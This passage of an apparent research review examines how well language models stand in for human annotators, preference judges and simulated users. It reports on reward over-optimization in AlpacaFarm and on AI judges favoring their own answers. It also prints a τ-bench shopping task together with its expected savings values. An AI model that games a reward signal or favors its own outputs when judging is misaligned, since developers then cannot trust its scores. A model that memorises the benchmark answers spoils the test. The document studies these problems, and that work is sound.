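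With a standard prompt, models passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset pairs. The figure rose to 47% when each model used whichever prompt worked best, though this is somewhat generous because it gives a model several chances to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

Every model passed at judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on the datasets about persuasion, hate speech or loneliness. Agreement among the three human labels in the loneliness data was 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it fell to 0.61 or lower when a model's label replaced one of them. Close agreement among people therefore doesn't mean a task is easy for a model.

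Passing the test shows that a model is about as good as the people in the sample, who may not be very good. Omar and colleagues checked this on photographs with known answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But when people barely agree with one another, even random labels can pass. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, which rules out most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs.

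### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

Researchers usually collect labels to test a hypothesis, for example that Conservative Party manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A model can label nearly every sentence correctly and still give the wrong result. Suppose a sample has 1,000 sentences from each party, and half of each party's sentences are right-wing. A model mistakes 50 left-wing Conservative sentences for right-wing ones and 50 right-wing Labour sentences for left-wing ones. It is 95% accurate, but it labels 55% of the Conservative sentences and 45% of the Labour sentences as right-wing, a highly significant difference where none exists.

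Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They had 18 models repeat 37 labeling tasks from published research, with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with human labels and once with model labels. The name "LLM hacking" refers to *p*-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, but the errors can also be accidental.

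The table shows how often the conclusions differed. The overall rate averages two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference and one for hypotheses where they do.

| Source of the labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
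| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

GPT-4o had the lowest overall rate of the 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The smallest Llama was hardly better than random labels.

Some of these errors are minor. For example, a *p*-value of 0.04 from human labels and 0.06 from the model's labels counts as an error, although the two results are almost the same. Error rates were highest near the 0.05 threshold, but they remained substantial far from it. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size of that difference was off by about 40% on average.

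A dishonest researcher could do much more damage by choosing among models and prompts. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had no real one, hide 98% of the real differences, and reverse 68% of them. The number of attempts explains part of this. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 attempts, and 90 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. But false differences were still possible for about 70% of hypotheses using only the seven best models.

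High accuracy offered only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. But a sample this small misses many real differences, and so do statistical corrections that combine the two kinds of label. The simplest safeguard against cherry-picking is to choose the settings in advance and report the results for all of them, as Cummins recommends for simulated surveys.

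### What a majority vote leaves out

Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labelers disagreed, to get reliable correct answers. This makes sense when a text has a correct label, but when the task is to judge offensiveness, it would throw away some of the most useful information.

Majority voting has a similar effect. If five of eight raters find a comment harmless and three find it offensive, the comment gets the same label as if all eight had found it harmless. Training a model on these labels, or scoring it against them, does not reward it for representing the three who disagreed. Calderon and colleagues point out that the one rater who notices offensive content often belongs to an underrepresented group.

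The standard form of their test doesn't solve this problem, because its ideal labeler always gives the majority's label. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters, Omar and colleagues found that a model usually passed if it followed the larger group and rarely if it followed the smaller one. They suggest running the test within each group, which requires at least three labels per item from every group.

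Averaging the ratings can hide disagreement too. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment criticizing politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated its offensiveness on a five-point scale. Two men chose the second-lowest rating and two chose the middle one. Two women chose the lowest rating, one chose the middle and one chose the highest. The average was the same for both groups, although the women disagreed much more than the men.

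### Annotators with a persona

One proposed way to recover these differences is to simulate a panel of raters by having the model rate each text under many personas, such as a Black woman in her forties with a college degree.

The method can work only if such facts help predict people's ratings, and they usually help little. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) fitted a regression to each of ten datasets, on subjects such as toxicity, politeness and irony, to separate the effect of the rater's characteristics from the effect of the text. The characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings. For comparison, personal characteristics and attitudes explained 72% of the variation in Americans' votes for president in 2012.

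For offensiveness the figure was 2.9%, so predictions from those facts alone would correlate with real ratings at only about √0.029 ≈ 0.17. The regression was simple and ignored combinations of characteristics, so the true limit may be somewhat higher.

Adding personas to the prompt therefore made little difference. It raised the share of variation that GPT-4 explained from 3% to 5% on irony, but lowered it from 16% to 12% on one toxicity dataset. However, the models could use informative personas. On survey questions where people's characteristics mattered more, a model with 70 billion parameters captured up to 81% of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain.

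Later work suggests that personas can also make simulated ratings less accurate. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models on intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, comparing each model's distribution of ratings with those of real groups. Without a persona, the models generally came closest to White and college-educated raters. Adding a persona had little effect on average in post-trained models because it brought them closer to majority groups but moved them further from minority groups. The match worsened most for offensiveness, especially when the persona combined two characteristics. In the Reddit example, Llama 70B with a female persona gave a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all", which only half of the women had chosen.

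*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also found that personas often fail for the groups they are supposed to represent. More detailed profiles don't reliably fix this, since *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding attributes can reduce agreement with people.

### Learning from a rater's own labels

Training doesn't teach a model much about demographic groups either. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on five datasets with about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people. They gave some versions each rater's age, gender, race and education, and gave others only an ID number that linked each person's ratings.

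When the test used new texts but raters from the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and each rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For raters who weren't in the training data, demographics made almost no difference.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that demographics had helped mostly because the model could use them to recognize individual raters. Nearly all of the gain came from raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, and there was little or no gain for raters who shared a common profile. Identification numbers also brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one on texts that divided people.

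Other studies have found demographics more useful. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), adding either demographics or survey answers improved predictions of individual ratings by about 10%. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) got its best results by combining demographics, survey answers and past ratings. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.69 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The model could also predict ratings well from the other information, without a rater's true demographics.

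A rater's rating history is therefore more promising than their demographics, but someone has to collect it from real people. A company could ask a varied panel to rate several hundred comments, then use a model to estimate how the same people would rate thousands more. But if the panel has no older raters, adding "aged 65" to the prompt is unlikely to reproduce older people's views.

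## Can an AI judge stand in for human preferences?

When people compare two chatbot answers, a good AI judge agrees with them about as often as they agree with one another. It is much worse at predicting what a particular user will prefer. A judge that usually agrees with the majority can still be consistently wrong about what everyone else prefers.

### Two kinds of judge, two uses

A developer can prompt an ordinary language model to judge which of two answers to a question is better, or train a reward model on human comparisons. A prompted judge needs no training data and can explain its verdict. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a reward model can be more accurate and cheaper to run when there are enough human comparisons from the right domain. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, raters chose the first answer, the second or a tie. A majority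 vote of eight prompted judges matched them only about half the time, and a single judge with 8 billion parameters did significantly better after training on human preferences.

Developers use judges both to evaluate systems and to train them. In an evaluation, the judge compares a new system's answers with those of a standard one, and the developer reports how often the new system wins. In training, a reward model learns from the judge's choices instead of human ones. The judge's mistakes matter more in training. Random mistakes on 10% of comparisons won't usually stop a judge from ranking two systems correctly over hundreds of questions, but training pushes a model toward whatever scores highest, including answers that score well by mistake.

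### The first comparisons with people

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had six models answer 80 two-part questions and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers. On the first part, GPT-4 agreed with these people on 85% of comparisons, while they agreed with one another on 81%. Those figures exclude ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With these included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choices among three options.

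Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two systems being compared, from about 70% when they were almost equally good to close to 100% when one was far better. A judge can therefore show high agreement on a test simply because most of the pairs are easy.

Anthropic had already used AI feedback in training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced all those for harmlessness with a language model's judgments. The model read two answers to a harmful request and one of 16 written principles, such as choosing what a wise and ethical person would say. Its probabilities for the two answers became the training labels. Crowd workers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it was almost never evasive.

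The comparison is somewhat biased toward AI feedback, because the instructions to the workers had changed. When Anthropic collected the older human labels, it asked only which answer was more harmless, and workers rewarded evasive answers. For the final test, it told workers to prefer answers that explained their objections. The model trained on AI feedback also developed faults when trained too long, such as telling people who sent harmful requests that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

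Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) ran a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained the same small model with either human or AI feedback and had people evaluate the results.

| Human evaluation | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

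When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the AI-trained one 50% of the time on summaries and 52% of the time on helpful dialogue. Neither result differed significantly from an even split.

The AI labels matched the human ones on at most 78% of summaries and 69% of helpful replies, but human raters agree with one another on only 73% to 77% of such summaries. A reward model also learns from thousands of comparisons, so random disagreements largely cancel out, though consistent mistakes would not. Even when a small labeler matched people on just 63% of summaries, people preferred the resulting model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives summarization and dialogue as examples of tasks where AI feedback can match human feedback, but warns that AI feedback inherits many of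 the problems of learning from human feedback.

### How judges stand in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026. They used the comparisons from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench, where people's preferences are the standard, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Their main measure is Cohen's kappa,

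κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | κ with human preferences | κ with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |

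Newer models are far better at recognizing correct answers but hardly better at matching human preferences, probably because people's disagreement with each other limits the preference score. If chance agreement is one third, the 63% agreement among Zheng and colleagues' raters corresponds to a κ of about (0.63 − 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 0.45, which most of these judges already match. A judge could still score somewhat higher by predicting the majority's choice better than a typical person does.

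Norman and colleagues emphasize instead that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds κ by 34 to 41 points for every judge. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If chance agreement were one-third, raw agreement of 85% would give a κ of 0.78, not 0.5. Most of the gap probably arises because their raw figure excludes ties and κ includes them. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement is 66%, which gives a κ of 0.49 at the same chance rate, within the range they report. Anyone comparing judges should therefore check how each score treats ties.

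A judge's rank on one test is a poor predictor of its rank on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have lowered some scores.

There is less evidence on specialist material. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on an AI coach for dental hygiene, reviews earlier studies which found that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. In one of those studies, two small judges gave nearly the same scores every time, but their scores correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

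### AlpacaFarm and the value of noise

Researchers can also use AI judges to compare training methods on simulated feedback before they pay for human feedback. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a system for this in *AlpacaFarm*. A small language model wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions, crowd workers and simulated raters both chose between the answers in each pair, and the researchers trained models on each set of choices.

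Dubois and colleagues created 13 simulated raters from three OpenAI models, using different prompts and examples. The raters agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, and another person did so 66% of the time. For the training data, they then replaced half of the simulated choices with coin flips, which reversed about a quarter of all the choices. The simulated choices cost $6 per thousand, a fiftieth of the price of human ones. The simulation ranked 11 systems almost exactly as the human version did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

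The deliberate mistakes were meant to reproduce over-optimization, in which a model gets better scores from the reward model while people like its answers less. One way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Suppose 1% of answers are strange in a way that people dislike but the reward model overrates. With 4 answers, the chance that at least one is strange is 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4%, so choosing the top score mostly helps. With 128 answers, the chance is 72%, so the method usually picks an answer that people dislike.

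People's ratings of models trained on human feedback rose and then fell as optimization continued. The noisy simulated raters produced the same pattern, but when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the choices, the results kept improving. A researcher relying on the single-prompt simulation would have concluded that picking the best of 1,024 answers was much better than reinforcement learning. With human feedback, it did worse, winning 51% of comparisons with a standard model, while reinforcement learning won 55%.

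Dubois and colleagues explain this by how much raters vary. They measured how often one choice differed from the majority of several others.

| Source of the choices | Choices that differ from the majority |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% |
| 13 simulated raters | 26% |
| Human raters | 35% |
| 13 simulated raters with coin flips | 43% |

A reward model can learn GPT-4's consistent choices quite accurately, which leaves few mistakes to exploit. Inconsistent choices make the reward model less accurate, probably most for unusual answers that appear in few comparisons. The random reversals mattered more than the number of raters. In a follow-up test without the reversals, even the group of 13 showed no over-optimization.

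The agreement with human data is less impressive than it sounds, because Dubois and colleagues chose the lowest reversal rate they tried that produced over-optimization, which was 25%. GPT-4 also judged the models trained on its own choices, so any mistake it made consistently would have gone unnoticed.

The realistic, noisy simulation was also a poor source of training data for a finished product. Human raters preferred the model trained on it in 43% of comparisons, no better than the 44% for the model it started from. The model trained on GPT-4's consistent choices won 50%, and the one trained on human choices won 55%. Developers therefore need a consistent judge to train a product and a noisy one to predict how training on human feedback will go.

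### Order

Many judges favor the answer they read first. To correct for this, developers run each comparison twice with the answers swapped.

Suppose a judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 45% when it comes second. A single run in the first order would look like a clear win for A. Zheng and colleagues would call this pair a tie, because the verdict changed. Lee and colleagues would average the two probabilities and train on a 62.5% preference for A. We can also separate the two influences. If *q* is A's lead in log-odds and *b* is the bonus for coming first,

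*q* + *b* = ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39

*q* − *b* = ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20

so *q* ≈ 0.59 and *b* ≈ 0.79. The judge does think A is better, but position counts for more than the difference between the answers.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used pairs of very similar answers to test whether the order of the answers changed a judge's verdict. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and the first Claude model for 24%. Norman and colleagues also showed judges every pair in both orders. The first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8 for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen nearly always repeated its verdict when given the same prompt again, so rerunning the prompt would not have revealed this bias.

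A judge can also favor the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, so that its bias averages out. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. The typical judge changed about 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Swapping removes the advantage of coming first, but it can't show which answer is better when the verdict changes.

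### Length and style

Zheng and colleagues tested for a bias toward length by taking 23 answers containing lists and adding a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and the first Claude model rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Norman and colleagues instead correlated the verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers, and found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the padding test, because longer answers are often more complete and a correlation can't separate a preference for length from a preference for content. Researchers can adjust for length by estimating the verdict if both answers were equally long, but this may also remove credit for useful detail.

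People, like AI judges, tend to prefer longer answers. In AlpacaFarm, human raters chose the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated raters 64%. Human raters chose answers with lists 69% of the time and simulated raters 63%. Removing a judge's preference for length would make it worse at predicting these people's choices, though perhaps better at recognizing good answers.

Style can raise a judge's scores much more than knowledge does. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on about 3,000 good conversations. GPT-4's average rating of the model's answers rose from 2.7 to 6.0 out of 10, while the model's score on a broad knowledge test rose only from 35% to 37%. Some of the improvement in ratings is real, since a base model isn't much use in a conversation. But a developer who looked only at the ratings could easily overestimate what the model had learned.

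### A judge's own answers

Judges may also favor their own answers, a tendency known as self-preference. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and the first Claude model gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the researchers thought the data were too limited to settle the question. *UDA* (2025) compared judges with one another on a set of difficult questions and found self-preference ranging from −38% to +90%, where a negative figure means the judge underrated its own answers.

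The difficulty is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Researchers have tried several ways to separate bias from quality:

- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score the judge gives its own answer.
- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the judge's ranking of its own answer with how a panel of other judges ranks the same answer.
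- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong, and compares how often the judge prefers it with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

The last method can change the conclusion greatly. If a judge prefers its own wrong answers 30% of the time and another model's wrong answers 25% of the time, only 5 percentage points are self-preference, and the other 25 are ordinary mistakes on hard questions.

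Even with such controls, the evidence conflicts. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that every judge ranked its own medical answers more favorably than the outside panel did. Removing the grading rubric did not weaken the effect, and naming the models reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names does not solve the problem. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models judged selections instead of written answers, and self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false.

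It would explain these results if judges respond to something in the text of their own answers, since a selection has no writing style to recognize. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger self-preference when judges correctly recognized their own outputs. But self-preference remained among texts that the judge found about equally predictable, so familiar wording isn't the whole explanation.

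Developers can avoid having a model judge itself, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models from the same family or with similar behavior. Using judges from several companies should reduce this bias, but it won't remove mistakes that all the judges share. *LLMAdBench*, which used eight judges, shows that adding judges doesn't necessarily add independent judgments.

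### Whose preference?

Human agreement scores depend on which humans took part. Zheng and colleagues relied mainly on graduate students. Dubois and colleagues started with 34 crowd workers and kept the 16 who agreed best with the researchers on a qualification test. They later dropped one worker whose choices agreed with GPT-4's only about half the time. That worker may have been careless, but dropping them made the human standard more like the model being tested.

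*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) can be used to study whose preferences an AI judge predicts. It contains ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples chosen to represent the British and American populations, and it links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Many of the conversations concern values and controversial subjects.

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) used PRISM and other datasets to test whether AI judges could predict a person's choice between two options from that person's profile. GPT-4 was right 73% of the time on PRISM and 64% on Pew survey questions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On a sample of the survey questions, people who read the same profiles did about as well as GPT-4 (63% versus 62%).

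The person's profile made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy on PRISM. When Dong and colleagues removed everything from it except religion, GPT-4 was still right 73% of the time. The model was mostly predicting which answer people in general would prefer, and in many pairs one answer was obviously better. On the survey questions, which have no better or worse answer, the same change lowered accuracy from 63% to 59%.

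Dong and colleagues also asked the judges how certain they were. When GPT-4 put its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it was right 91% of the time on PRISM and 80% of the time on the survey questions. Certainty ratings are therefore useful for deciding when to trust a judge, but GPT-4 was that certain on only 12% of the PRISM pairs and 16% of the survey questions, so someone still has to ask people about the rest.

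### Newer personalized judges

In recent tests, agreement between AI judges and people ranges from nearly perfect to no better than chance, mainly because the tests measure different things. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of pairs, but the judge and the raters both had a rubric stating what the user wanted. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science students read users' profiles and chose the more personalized answers, and a judge matched their majority choice 90% of the time. Neither figure measures agreement with the users themselves.

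Judges do much worse when they have to work out what someone wants. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found that they could not reliably predict how satisfied real users of a research assistant were, whether the prompt contained six examples, three or none. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), ratings of personalized answers by stronger judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. Small reward models trained on human ratings did about as well. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another.

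Training on a user's own history may help more. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) gave a small judge a description of each user and had it choose between possible texts. It chose correctly 49.9% of the time. A reward model trained on users' histories selected texts that were about 15% closer to what the users had written than randomly selected texts were. But this test measured overlap in wording, and people may not prefer the text that most resembles their own.

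Another approach replaces the raters as well as the judge. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) created 1,586 synthetic people from American census data and used a language model to choose between answers on their behalf, producing 317,200 comparisons. Human judges checked how well models could play these roles. The dataset lets researchers test whether a system can adapt to many different users, but a high score means the system matches a model's predictions of what these people would choose. If the model relies on stereotypes, reproducing them raises the system's score.

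Researchers often don't say whom their synthetic personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used them and found that only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness. Real survey answers are probably a better starting point than invented personas. In a test on India, *PLURAL* (2026) found that preference data built from such answers aligned models with people's values better than data built from invented personas did.

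### What agreement with the majority hides

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users belong to one group and 10% to another, and the groups prefer different answers on 30 of 100 pairs. A judge that always picks the larger group's favorite agrees with the majority on every pair, and with the average user 97% of the time (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70). But it is wrong for the smaller group on all 30 pairs where the groups differ.

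Such disagreement is common. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined a large set of survey questions asked in different countries and found that, for 57% of question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. A system that always gives the highest-scoring answer does not reflect this disagreement.

Choosing a single winner can also discard an answer that many people would have accepted, a problem that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes formally. If 70% of people accept answer A, 60% accept answer B and everyone accepts at least one, a majority rule picks A. The other 30% then get an answer they reject, although they would all have accepted B.

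As Omar and colleagues suggest for labeling, developers can test a judge separately within each group, and especially on the pairs where groups disagree.

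## Do simulated users behave like the people they replace?

Simulated users can follow simple instructions reliably, but they are usually politer and more cooperative than real people, so an AI agent can perform better in tests with them than it would with real customers. Training an assistant on conversations with simulated users has sometimes improved its performance with real users and sometimes made no difference.

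### What a simulated user does

A fixed list of questions can't fully test a customer service agent, because what a customer says next depends on the agent's last reply. Somebody has to supply an order number when the agent asks for one, or object when it proposes the wrong refund. Hiring people for this is expensive. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid participants $10 per conversation with a writing assistant in *CollabLLM*, whereas the simulated customer in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) cost about $0.23 per task.

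Researchers simulated users long before language models could write convincing messages. Early simulators for dialogue systems followed rules, as Naous, Laban and colleagues recount in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). Each had a goal, such as booking a table for four at a cheap Italian restaurant, and chose its next move from an agenda of things it still had to say or ask. Later simulators used neural networks to track the conversation and choose the user's actions.

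Today developers usually prompt a language model with a goal, some facts that the agent doesn't know, sometimes a persona, and a rule for ending the conversation. In one τ-bench task, GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, an online shopper who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad and very brief. The agent doesn't see these instructions. It can look up and change the shop's records, but must follow the shop's written policy. The model playing Mei sees only the agent's messages, and writes a stop marker when the conversation is over.

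The shop accepts only one return or exchange per order, so the agent should process the return and nothing else. τ-bench then calculates

score = (records correct) × (information given)

where each part is 0 or 1. The agent gets the second point only if its messages contain both savings, 54.04 and 41.64.

### When the customer makes the mistake

If the model playing Mei forgets her preference and approves the exchange, the agent scores zero for doing what she asked, because the shop's records don't match the expected ones. Yao and colleagues describe a similar case in which the simulated customer didn't check a lamp's features before accepting the agent's recommendation. They argue that real customers make mistakes too and that agents should cope with them. This defense is reasonable if simulated customers make about the same mistakes as people, about as often.

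In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had annotators check the simulated customers in a later version of the test. The annotators found errors in 40% of shop conversations and 47% of airline conversations. The errors made the task impossible in 12% of all shop conversations and 13% of all airline conversations. If 12% of conversations are impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 88%. To test consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of how often an agent completes the same task eight times in a row. If the errors occurred at random, a perfect agent would do this only 0.88⁸ ≈ 36% of the time.

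Barres and colleagues reduced the problem in a new set of tasks about faulty mobile phones. The simulated customer has a simulated phone, and when the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer checks the phone instead of making up an answer. Only 6% of these conversations contained an error that made the task impossible.

### A model trained to be the user

Most simulated users are post-trained assistants playing the role of a user. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model on the human side of about 344,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o summarize what each person wanted, then trained an 8-billion-parameter base model to predict each of the person's messages from the summary and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation where the person had. The table compares the resulting model, UserLM-8b, with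 GPT-4o playing a user.

| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Ending the conversation at the right point (score out of 100) | 1 | 64 | Not measured |
| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 94% | Not measured |

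For the last measure, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know the answer and asked the user for it. GPT-4o usually went back to being an assistant and answered its own question. The less capable GPT-4o mini stayed in role 80% of the time, so a better assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user.

Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o assist simulated users with 65 math and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted the same tasks. UserLM also revealed less of the information in the task (about 76%, compared with 85% for GPT-4o) and much more often added demands that weren't in the task. Some of the drop in score may therefore come from missing information, since an assistant can't solve a math problem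 if the user leaves out one of the numbers, however natural the user's writing is.

Later evidence suggests that UserLM makes tasks harder for agents than real people do. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), agents succeeded on 61% of τ²-bench tasks with people and 22% with UserLM. The user was the main cause of 21% of the failures with people and 75% of those with UserLM. When failures caused by the user or the test itself were excluded, the success rates were 75% with people and 70% with UserLM. Most of the extra difficulty therefore came from UserLM's mistakes. UserLM was trained on ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, which rarely require a user to keep to a detailed set of facts.

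### People in the customer's place

Two studies from early 2026 had people play the τ-bench customers while the agent stayed the same. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the United States on 165 shop and airline tasks, with three human conversations per task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with the most favorable one.

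About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% of people's. In one task, the agent asked a customer returning an air purifier for a name and ZIP code. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person took eight. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong flight reservation. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologized and asked the agent to add three bags to it anyway.

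These participants were also playing a role, since none of them owned a faulty air purifier. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the person had played the role well, which may have removed some of the least cooperative people. Real customers could therefore differ from the simulators even more.

People's judgments of which conversations had succeeded also differed from τ-bench's scores. They judged 71% of the conversations that scored zero to be successful, and 33% of those with full marks to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of them may have missed mistakes in records they couldn't see, but a company that cares about customer satisfaction can't rely on the score alone.

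### Dialect, age and country

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated customers represent some groups better than others. They ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). The simulated average across these 18 tasks was therefore 50% by design. People from four countries each attempted four of the tasks with the same agent.

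The calibration gap is the average difference, ignoring its direction, between the human and simulated success rates at each level of difficulty.

| Group | Success rate | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
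| Aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The average for speakers of Standard American English almost exactly matches the simulated 50%, but only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Across all the American participants, the agent succeeded on 31% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and on 39% of those it had completed 60% of the time. Chance probably explains some of the first difference, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth attempt. It can't explain the differences between groups, because they all drew from the same 18 tasks.

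The gap between the two American dialects remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, though that comparison includes only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

A persona can easily get such differences wrong. In the phone tasks of τ²-bench, the difficult customer is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming, and the easy one is a 41-year-old office administrator. But among people who speak Standard American English, the agent in the shop tasks did slightly better with those over 55 than with those under 35.

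### Which faults matter

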